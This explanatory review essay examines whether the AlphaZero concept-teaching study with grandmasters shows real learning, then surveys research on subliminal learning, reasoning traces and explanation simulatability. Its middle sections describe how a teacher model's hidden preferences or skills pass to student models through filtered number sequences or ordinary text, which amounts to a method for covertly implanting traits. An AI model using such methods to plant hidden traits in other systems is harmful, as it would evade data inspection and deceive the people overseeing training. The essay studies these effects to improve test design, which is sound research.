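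This is some evidence that the directions influence AlphaZero's moves, but the effect could also come from shrinking the original activations. The researchers chose β = 0.01, which makes the part added along *v* only a hundredth as large as the part removed from *z*, so the intervention mostly shrinks *z*. In tuning runs on layer 19, raising β from 0.01 to 0.25 made the added part 25 times larger but changed the share of puzzles solved by less than half a percentage point. Shrinking the activations without adding *v*, or adding a random vector of the same length, would show how much the concept itself contributes. Better vectors did help more, which suggests that the concept contributes something.

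A bigger limitation is that people had already labelled all these themes. The preprint reports no amplification test for the newly discovered concepts, so the claim that AlphaZero uses them in its play rests on how the researchers found them, by comparing lines it preferred with lines it rejected.

### The grandmasters' lessons

The preprint names four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) notes that each has won a world title in classical, blitz or women's classical chess. The published results do not show which player earned which score.

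The experiment had three phases, and the players worked at home in their own time:

1. In two hours, each player tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts.
2. In one hour, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line and some alternatives.
3. In another two hours, they tried new puzzles drawn from the same concepts.

The researchers randomly split the puzzles between the first and third phases. The concepts had no names, and nothing showed which puzzles shared one, so the players had to infer the concepts from AlphaZero's moves.

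In the first puzzle for one concept, White can develop a bishop to a natural square at once, and the grandmaster chose this move. AlphaZero first sends the bishop two squares further, which tempts Black into a pawn move that weakens the king's defences, and then brings it back to the natural square. The weakness makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn push in front of its own king, which players normally avoid. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the last.

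Schut and colleagues describe this concept as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's pieces, but concede that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common. The grandmaster's improvement doesn't show what they have in common either, since a player could learn to find such moves without being able to say what unites them.

The grandmasters sometimes failed to learn a concept. The preprint describes one who was taught a concept that involved gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn. He or she found AlphaZero's move in the first phase but rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle in the last phase. The researchers concluded that this player had not learned the concept and suggested that teaching it might require more examples.

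### How strong is the evidence that they improved?

All four players did better in the last phase. The percentages in the preprint match the counts in the journal version, with one exception.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) or 7 of 16 (44%) |
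| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) or 24 of 52 (46%) |

The journal version gives the fourth player's final score as 7 out of 15 but lists the improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16.

*Fisher's exact test*, applied to the totals, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the 37 correct answers had fallen at random among all the attempts. That probability is 2.4% with 51 final puzzles and 4.0% with 52. Both results are statistically significant by the usual 5% standard.

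However, the test treats every attempt as independent, and these attempts came from four people working on 13 concepts. Puzzles for the same concept are meant to require the same idea, so whether a player grasps that idea may affect several results at once. A good or bad day would also affect all of a player's results. The 103 or 104 attempts therefore contain less information than the same number of independent ones, and the test understates the uncertainty.

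Counting each concept as one observation avoids part of this problem. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If gains and losses were equally likely, ten changes would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time. Counting each player as one observation leaves only four results. All four were gains, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen. The totals also depend heavily on the first grandmaster, who went from zero to five. Without that player, the p-value from Fisher's test rises to 0.17 or 0.25, depending on how the disputed puzzle is counted.

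Schut and colleagues report stronger evidence than these calculations suggest. They give a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is right, since 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts comes to 0.85, but the standard error seems too small given the other results. Each concept's change should be a whole number of puzzles, and two of the changes were negative. The smallest ordinary standard error that fits those facts is about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with about seven using the published figures.

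Judging by these numbers, the players probably got better at matching AlphaZero, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and want a larger study before anyone draws statistical conclusions.

### What the grandmasters may have learned

The study had no comparison group, so the gain could have come from practice with the format or from a general sense of how AlphaZero plays. After seeing a dozen of its solutions, a strong player might notice that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to material and more to space and active pieces, and choose moves accordingly. The player could then improve without learning any of the concepts the vectors were supposed to capture. A comparison group could, for example, have spent the same hour studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, which would have shown whether the particular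 concepts mattered.

Schut and colleagues answer the related worry about priming by arguing that players at this level already look for complex, counterintuitive moves and should be harder to prime than weaker players. This is plausible, but it does not rule out the more specific possibility that the players learned what kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to choose.

The final puzzles had to be new, and the puzzles were split at random, so neither phase should be easier on average. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder by chance. Giving half the players the two sets in the opposite order would have helped separate the effect of the lesson from the difficulty of the puzzles.

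The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could find an equally good move and receive no credit. In one drawn position from the preprint, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forces the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that other moves also kept the draw and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". The researchers deliberately kept puzzles in which the best move was only slightly better than the alternatives, because removing them would have left mostly short tactical problems. Scoring each move by how much it improved or damaged the position would have distinguished playing better chess from imitating AlphaZero more closely.

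The marking could also have pushed the scores up or down. The researchers marked an answer wrong if the player chose the right move but gave incorrect reasons in the written comments. This is stricter than counting correct moves and closer to a test of understanding, but it relies on judgment, and the preprint doesn't mention hiding from the marker which phase an answer came from. The researchers noticed that players in the last phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, so the scores may understate what the players had learned.

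Later descriptions of the study are less cautious than the study itself. Hewitt and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with it, write that the concepts "are successfully taught" to the four grandmasters and that this shows the concepts were alien but learnable. The scores are compatible with that reading, but also with the grandmasters becoming familiar with AlphaZero's unusual play.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

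Later chess research has mostly developed other ways of explaining engines, and has not repeated the experiment with new players. Nie, Badrinath and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that few studies have used the knowledge of superhuman game-playing programs to teach people. Their system uses 1.5 billion past attempts on Chess.com to learn which puzzles to recommend, and does not try to transfer an engine's concepts. They estimate its benefit from the same records.

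Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose replacing the fixed puzzles with a conversation. A version of AlphaZero built on a language model would work out what a player already understands, design puzzles just beyond that level, and answer questions. This could improve the lessons, but the results would be harder to interpret because every player would receive a different lesson. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that controlled comparisons would become very difficult.

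In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) avoid treating the engine's move as the only correct answer. They give a player a written description of an engine's strategy, let the player finish the puzzle, and have an engine evaluate the final position. The description's score is the improvement over the same player's result without it. They also try several replies by the opponent, so a player who has only memorised the main line will do badly. When two language models were the players, the names of the relevant concepts usually helped little on their own, because they don't specify what to do. The player can see the description throughout the puzzle, so the score measures how well it communicates a plan, not whether the player has learned anything lasting.

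Another weakness of the grandmasters' test is that it contained only prototypes of the concepts, so the players never had to recognise where a concept does not apply. Press and Golubev (2026) address this in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They ask language models for motifs, which are yes-or-no properties that should hold after a good move and fail after a weaker one. They also test each motif on "nearby negatives", positions in which the player starts with the good move but later makes a mistake and loses the advantage. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the good line from the weak one but still be true after the mistake, which shows that it does not explain the advantage.

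A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three kinds of position. When Press and Golubev asked Anthropic's Fable 5 for motifs directly, it averaged 3.1%. When the model first built a collection of motifs and checked them against 200,000 positions, its average rose to 29.6%. Fifteen titled players compared explanations that eight models had produced with each method, and they preferred those from the second method 59.9% of the time, with a confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9%. Press and Golubev did not test whether the motifs improved anyone's play, and they say that their score does not measure an engine's internal reasoning. But nearby negatives would be easy to add to a teaching test. If a small change to the position made AlphaZero's kind of move bad, a grandmaster who had learned the concept should stop playing it, whereas one who had only picked up the style might continue.

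Chess960, a variant that starts with the pieces on each side's back row shuffled, can also be used to test whether a concept extends beyond familiar positions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level. Simple tests could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones. That fits the decision to look for unfamiliar concepts late in AlphaZero's network, although the deeper layers may hold the same concepts in a form the tests could not detect. In Chess960, the network's strength fell close to amateur level. As Lomasov and colleagues point out, the AlphaZero study used only standard chess positions, so it leaves open whether the concepts its students learned would still apply in Chess960.

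## When students learn without the intended content

AlphaZero's students improved even on positions that had nothing to do with the concept in their lesson, so the lesson gave them more than the concept. In experiments on language models, a student network can even pick up a preference or skill from teacher outputs that have no visible connection to it, and it can benefit from written reasoning that is wrong. In both situations, the student does better on new cases without having learned what the lesson appears to be about.

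### Preferences hidden in number sequences

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named *subliminal learning*. They instructed a language model to love owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the model, without the instruction, on only the numbers the first had generated. After this training, the second copy named owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

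In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. A typical prompt gives five numbers and asks for up to ten more, with at most three digits each. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format and train the student on the rest. They then ask the student for its favourite animal, wording the question 50 ways.

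A student trained on 25,800 sequences from a teacher told to love cats named cats in 3% of its answers when training could change all its parameters freely. A student trained on the same number of sequences with a rank-1 adapter, which limits the change in each weight matrix to a single direction, named cats in 87%. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference for cats.

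These percentages are close to the largest effect the method can produce, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave each kind of student the strongest preference. When they instead chose the rate at which students best predicted held-out number sequences, students still acquired preferences for cats and dolphins, but barely acquired those for owls and dogs.

Filtering removes any mention of animals, and nobody has found a hidden code that a reader could learn. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to inspect the data and also placed examples in a model's prompt without training it. Neither method revealed the trait. The effect also largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. If the numbers carried a message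 about owls, a different model should be able to read it too.

### A skill learned from unrelated answers

The same thing can happen with skills, which are closer to a chess concept than a favourite animal is. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count how often a letter appears in a string of words, a task language models often get wrong. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers removed everything that mentioned counting letters or spelling, and trained a student on the rest.

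On 3,300 new counting questions, the student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, which move information between words, in both the teacher and the student, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%.

This result clearly passes a teaching test by the usual standards. The student was poor at the task and improved on new cases, while a control student given the same instructions did not improve. Suppose a researcher had chosen those 11,000 instructions because they scored highest along a direction in the teacher that the researcher had named "attention to spelling". The student's gain would have seemed to confirm that name, even though the lesson contained no spelling. The researcher could have caught the mistake by training another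 student on the same teacher's answers to randomly chosen instructions, because that student would also have learned to count.

The student can also acquire an ability it lacked entirely. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, which turned four numbers into four others. A student trained on unrelated text from the teacher, with all digits removed, explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a straight-line fit to the inputs. This worked only when the student learned to imitate the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A student that saw only the words the teacher produced learned to answer with four numbers but explained none of the variation. Training on probabilities, as in the AlphaZero study, can therefore pass on more unintended content than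 training only on the teacher's chosen outputs.

### Why imitating one output improves another

The importance of a shared base model follows from how networks learn to imitate. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and a little extra training changes the teacher's weights by *d*. The student now has to match one number that the teacher outputs for some input. Let *g* list how fast that number changes with each weight. The gap between the two outputs is then about *g* · *d*, and a small training step to close it changes the student's weights by

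step = η(*g* · *d*)*g*

where η is a positive constant that sets the size of the step. The inner product of this step with *d* measures whether the student has moved in the same direction as the teacher:

*d* · step = η(*g* · *d*)²

A square cannot be negative, so to a first approximation the step never takes the student in the opposite direction, whatever the input was.

For example, suppose the network has two weights. The teacher's training changed them by *d* = (0.1, 0.2), and *g* = (3, −1). The output gap is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.03, −0.01). The second weight moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the inner product with *d* is 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001, so the student still moved slightly in the teacher's direction overall.

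If the change in the teacher's weights came from one small training step on a task, it points in the direction that reduces the task's error fastest. A student that moves even slightly in that direction will also get better at the task, even though it was imitating something else. This argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because most of the gap between their outputs then comes from the different starting points, and closing that gap need not help with the task.

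Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering any output the teacher generates. How much the student learns still depends on the material. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that the student can learn nothing about the task from inputs that affect different weights from those the task relies on, and that it learns less when it has few outputs to imitate. The arrangement is the same when an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero learns from the finished program, so some improvement on any position was to be expected.

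### From one step to many

The proof covers only the first training step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher whose weights have moved far from the initialization it shares with the student may be better at its task but pass on a smaller share of what it learned.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the argument still holds over longer training. They used small networks and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten. The student started with the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, so its training data contained no digits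 or digit labels.

Over 100 runs, the students still classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% from guessing. At 78% of training steps, the update that improved imitation also pointed towards better digit recognition. The agreement was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones), but it added up over many steps.

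Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10%, while the students matched the three extra outputs as well as before. Some fall was inevitable, since the intervention deletes whatever directly helps with digits, but the result also shows that no indirect effect of the training made up for the loss. A related method that weakened the agreement early in training left accuracy at 49%.

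### Does the student learn a steering vector?

The argument from shared weights explains why a student moves towards its teacher but not what changes inside a language model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a *steering vector*, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They compared the average change that the instruction to love an animal caused in the teacher's activations with the average change that training caused in the student's. The two directions grew more alike during training, while the change in students trained on ordinary numbers bore little resemblance to the teacher's.

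They also removed the teacher's direction while the teacher generated the numbers, which eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. In the trained student, restoring the original model's value along the learned direction removed more than half of the new preference. Adding the learned direction to an untrained model produced much of the preference.

If this account is right, the student acquires a direction that shapes the teacher's behaviour, which is what a teaching test is supposed to detect. But it acquires the direction from examples in which no reader could find the concept, so the visible content of those examples would not show what the direction encodes.

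The account may also explain why transfer depends on the teacher and student sharing a model. A steering vector has side effects on unrelated outputs, such as numbers, and these side effects differ from model to model. Hadley and Gultepe found supporting evidence when they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. If transfer had depended on meaningful associations with the numbers, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it.

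But a single steering vector does not explain every result. Hadley and Gultepe found a matching vector in students of directly steered teachers, but not in students of teachers given a written instruction. Their result may differ from Blank and colleagues' partly because they compared the students with a vector derived from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the instruction itself. The letter-counting experiment is harder to reconcile with the account. The best single vector that Dubiński and colleagues could train reached 48.8% accuracy on ordinary questions but 0% when the answer was between 11 and 15, a range missing from the teacher's training. Their best subliminal student reached 11.1% on those questions.

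Blank and colleagues also found that preferences for animals whose vectors could not steer the model, including rabbits and frogs, did not transfer. Feng and colleagues transferred the rabbit and frog preferences strongly in the same model, using a rank-1 adapter and a suitable learning rate. A trait that fails to transfer may only need different training settings.

### Exceptions to the shared-model condition

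Several experiments in 2026 found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker than transfer between copies of the same model. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data with the same settings named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers.

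Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) conducted the most systematic study, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used families of small language models that differ in only one or two respects, such as starting weights or the order of training data. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student had.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
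|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is above chance in every row, so shared starting weights are not strictly necessary, but they make a large difference. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

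Part of the signal in these small models was simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer within the same model in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. In earlier studies of larger models, shuffling the numbers across replies removed most of the effect.

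Using different models for the teacher and student offers less protection when the student learns from probabilities. In a second set of experiments, students wrote their own text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of them the teacher from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model did. The teacher's probabilities covered animal names, even though no animals appeared in the text. When Tang and colleagues kept only the teacher's ten most likely words and excluded animal names, transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished, but some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

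Ordinary text can also hide content. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes teachers that answer everyday instructions while favouring something, such as Catholicism, and shows that the preference can survive heavy filtering and pass to other model families. The text does contain clues, although the transfer at first looked like subliminal learning without a shared model. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 answers from the Catholicism data. Students trained on a new, more strictly filtered version of the data named Catholicism about half as often. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that even simple measures of word meaning can identify the hidden topic.

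### Wrong reasoning with right answers

Many developers train small language models on *reasoning traces*, the step-by-step text that a larger model writes before its answer. A student may improve after this training without learning the reasoning, even though the traces are written in words, which a reader can check more easily than numbers.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested this by training one group of students on traces known to be correct, another on traces known to be incorrect, and a third on answers without traces. One question lists a man's jobs with dates and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University. The correct trace classifies the relation between the two jobs as "during", then quotes the fact that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect trace names a different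 relation and quotes an irrelevant job. Both traces end with the correct answer.

The questions came from three collections: CoTemp, on events that overlap in time; MARCO, on real search queries; and bAbI, on short reasoning puzzles. The table shows the percentage of final answers each student got right.

| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
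| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons. Their largest advantage was eight points, for the small Llama model on bAbI. On CoTemp, the two small students did better with incorrect traces. For Qwen the difference was 11 points, too large to attribute to the choice of 950 test questions. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that students learn the format of a trace rather than its meaning.

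Qwen on MARCO, the only case in which traces helped a lot, is the most useful row for a teaching test. Correct traces raised accuracy by 22.9 points over answers alone, but incorrect traces raised it by 16.9, so about three quarters of the gain didn't require correct reasoning. Comparing only correct traces with answers alone would have made the whole gain appear to come from the content.

The incorrect traces may still have contained some useful information. Students trained on them quoted the right fact in 57% and 74% of their own traces on CoTemp, and on MARCO they did so more often than students trained on correct traces, though lenient scoring could also explain these results. The comparison is cleaner on bAbI, where students trained on incorrect traces never quoted the right facts but still answered 95% and 86% of the questions correctly.

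The study's best-known figure, given in its abstract, is that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems. The abstract doesn't specify which problems, but the figure is probably the share of CoTemp problems on which a student got both the trace and the answer right. A share like this can be low simply because students write few correct traces, so it doesn't show how often a correct trace leads to a correct answer. The study also reports that correct traces preceded wrong answers in 94.76% of MARCO cases. This cannot be a share of all the questions, since that student answered 33.7% of them correctly.

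Bhambri and colleagues summarise similar results from a companion study by Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), who trained networks from scratch to solve mazes, using traces that recorded the steps of a standard search algorithm. Accuracy held up even when the researchers swapped the training traces between problems.

### Useful traces that people found hard to follow

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace on CoTemp questions: long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and the short, verified traces from the main experiment. Each person saw five examples of only one kind.

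People's ratings of the traces were almost the reverse of the training results. R1's traces produced the most accurate students for every model except one, and the verified traces produced the least accurate. People gave R1's traces 3.3 out of 5 for helping them understand the model's conclusion, and the verified traces 4.9. They rated the mental effort at 4.7 for R1's traces and 2.3 for the verified ones.

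This is good evidence that a trace can help a network without being easy for a person to follow. It is weaker evidence about why R1's traces helped, since they were also much longer and came only from questions R1 had answered correctly. The ratings measure plausibility, and nobody tested whether participants could answer new questions after reading the traces.

### Choosing the student and the control lesson

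These experiments matter for designing a teaching test. Suppose the bank built its loan model by giving a general-purpose model extra training, and the researchers use another copy of that general-purpose model as the student. They train the student on the loan model's verdicts for the applications that score highest along their direction, and it gets better at predicting new verdicts.

To find out how much of the gain comes from the shared weights, they could train a second copy on the loan model's answers to unrelated questions, such as customer enquiries about opening hours. If this copy also gets better at judging loans, a copy can improve without the high-scoring applications. One such control may not be enough, because some material passes on more from the teacher than other material does. Egan and colleagues suggest an improvement. They train copies of one model on several tasks, all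 with data from the same teacher, and look for the change that appears in every copy. Such a change is more likely to come from the teacher than from the content of the lessons.

A third copy could study the high-scoring applications with verdicts that the general model gave before it was trained on loans. Dubiński and colleagues used this control, which measures how much of the copy's improvement comes from practice with the material. It cannot separate the finding from everything else the loan model learned, so the lesson with unrelated answers is still needed.

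The researchers should also teach a student from a different model family. If it gains about as much as the copy did, shared weights are an unlikely explanation. If it gains nothing, they need to check that it could have learned the task. Dubiński and colleagues gave the letter-counting teacher's answers to Nemotron, a model from another family, and its accuracy was 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Training it directly on counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

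One student's failure to learn is weak evidence that the training data contained nothing to learn. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the written instruction that would make a set of number sequences most probable. They could recover the teacher's favourite animal even from data that had not changed the student, and some of those students acquired the preference when the training method changed. Tang and colleagues found that a model can be good at passing on a preference and poor at acquiring one, or the reverse.

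Even a student with an unrelated architecture may succeed without learning the intended content. It can pick up clues in the wording that the researchers overlooked, or simple statistics such as how often the teacher gives each answer. If it learns from the teacher's probabilities, it also receives information about outputs that never appear in the examples, so a comparison student should receive only the final verdicts. The student may also have improved partly by getting better at judging loans in general, as AlphaZero's students may have at chess.

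If the lesson includes written explanations, the researchers need two more groups of students, one given the verdicts alone and one given wrong explanations in the same format. The difference in results between students given right explanations and those given wrong ones is the part of the benefit that depends on the explanations' content. The wrong explanations have to be wrong about the finding, for example by citing the applicant's postcode where the right ones cite debt relative to income. The researchers should also check that students trained on the wrong explanations don't produce the right reasons anyway.

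## Explanations as an aid to training a student model

Researchers can measure what explanations add by training one student model on a teacher's outputs alone and another on the same outputs with explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Danish Pruthi and colleagues, preprint 2020, final version 2022) turned this comparison into a general measure of explanation quality. By its criterion, an explanation is good if it helps the student imitate the teacher on new inputs that come without explanations.

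### Simulation accuracy

Their example is a university admissions committee. A prospective applicant studies past applications and the committee's decisions, then predicts its decisions on new applications. The applicant should predict better if the committee gave an informative reason for each past decision. A stock reason, such as "we received too many applications", would not help.

The score for a student *S* and a teacher *T* is the *simulation accuracy*:

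*A*(*S*, *T*) = (test inputs on which *S* and *T* give the same output) / (all test inputs)

The value of the explanations is the difference they make:

gain = *A*(*S* trained with explanations, *T*) − *A*(*S* trained without explanations, *T*)

Both students learn from the teacher's outputs and never see the correct answers, so they get credit for reproducing the teacher's mistakes.

Suppose the student could also see explanations during the test. An explanation method for the bank's loan model could highlight the first field of every application the model refused and the second field of every application it accepted. A student who learned this code would predict every verdict without learning why the model reached it. This is an extreme case of *label leakage*, where an explanation reveals the answer. Genuine explanations can also leak the answer, so they are hard to tell apart from useless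 ones. The code doesn't help a student who takes the test without explanations, and it should add nothing during training, when the student already has the verdict.

Some researchers still supply explanations at test time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does so on the grounds that highlighted inputs, unlike written explanations, add no information. But the code in the loan example consists entirely of highlighted inputs.

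Another way to cheat would be to give the student all the teacher's parameters as the "explanation", since a student of the same design could copy them. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and by including students whose design differs from the teacher's.

### Two ways to learn from highlighted words

A student network needs some procedure for using the highlights. The first procedure Pruthi and colleagues tried, *attention regularisation*, works on networks with attention layers, which give each word a weight that controls how much it contributes to later processing. The student learns to put more of this weight on the highlighted words. Let α₁ be a distribution spread evenly over those words and α₂ the student's own attention weights. Training minimises

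prediction error + λ KL(α₁ ‖ α₂)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets how much the highlights matter. If a text has ten words, two of them highlighted, a student that attends equally to all ten has a divergence of about 1.61. A student that puts 40% of its attention on each highlighted word has a divergence of about 0.22.

In the other procedure, *multitask learning*, the student predicts both the teacher's output *y* and the set of highlighted words *e* from the input *x*. It uses largely the same parameters for both tasks, and training minimises

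−log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*e* | *x*)

If finding the important words and predicting the output require similar knowledge, practice at one should improve the other. This procedure also works for networks without attention.

Pruthi and colleagues first checked whether students could learn from good explanations at all. They used human teachers, who had labelled film reviews as positive or negative and marked the passages that supported each label. With 600 reviews, attention regularisation raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while multitask learning did not help. With 1,200 reviews, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 84.0% with attention regularisation and to 82.5% with multitask learning.

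They then damaged the human explanations by removing marked words at random, in steps from none to all. The correlation between the amount of damage and the student's accuracy was −0.72. The score therefore responds to explanation quality, at least for this simple kind of damage. Explanations that highlight plausible but wrong words would be a harder test.

### Comparing seven attribution methods

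In the main experiment, the teacher was a version of BERT that classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven *attribution methods*, which score each word by its importance to the model's output, and highlighted the highest-scoring 10% of words in each review.

The methods disagreed widely. Most pairs shared between 11% and 30% of their chosen words, while two random selections of 10% of the words would share about 10%. LIME, which removes words from a text and fits a simple model to the changes in output, shared 11% with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's responses to the text and to a reference input. The closest pair shared 49%. If a single set of words mattered most to the teacher, most of the methods must be missing many of them.

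The table gives some of the students' simulation accuracy in percent. The BiLSTM is an older type of network, here without attention. *Integrated gradients* adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one, and *layer conductance* applies a similar idea to a layer inside the network. The trivial explanations highlight the first tenth of a review if the teacher called it positive and the next tenth if the teacher called it negative.

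| Explanation | BERT, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | BERT, multitask, 8,000 reviews | BiLSTM, multitask, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM, multitask, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 94.9 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 94.5 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial | 82.8 | 93.8 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 95.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.7 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
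| The teacher's attention | 93.9 | 96.6 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

The teacher's attention weights made the best explanations overall, followed by integrated gradients. LIME and simple gradient methods were among the least useful. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations are no better than none, which is broadly right for the BERT students. With attention regularisation, trivial explanations were harmful because they directed the student's attention to uninformative words.

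The BiLSTM is an exception. With 4,000 reviews, trivial explanations raised its accuracy by 6.3 points and random ones by 4.7. Perhaps any second task helped this weak student learn from limited data. Random explanations produced two thirds of the 7-point gain from the teacher's attention, so most of that gain did not depend on which words the teacher highlighted. Random explanations are therefore a better baseline than no explanations.

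To see whether the ranking of methods depended on the student, Pruthi and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. For the same student, the rankings from the two training procedures had an average τ of 0.64. Between different students, the average was 0.65 with attention regularisation and 0.47 with multitask learning. Across all combinations of student and procedure it was 0.52, so about three quarters of the pairs of methods came out in the same order.

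They also report an average τ of 0.95 between students with different training settings, such as layer size and learning rate. The ranks they print for these students give a lower average, since two of the ten comparisons come to only about 0.64 and 0.77.

Other criteria favour different methods. LIME came first on two standard measures of how the teacher's output changes when only the highlighted words are kept or when they are removed. The rankings from these measures agreed only moderately with the student-based rankings (τ = 0.39). LIME may have had an advantage because it builds its explanations from texts with missing words, which both measures also use.

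### Thirty human students

Pruthi and colleagues also gave the test to 30 crowdworkers. Each saw 60 film reviews, 40 with highlights and 20 without, and had to guess how the model had classified the 20 without highlights. One group of workers saw highlights from LIME, another saw highlights from the model's attention, and a third saw randomly highlighted words. The model had misclassified half the reviews, so a worker who judged every review's sentiment correctly would have scored 50%.

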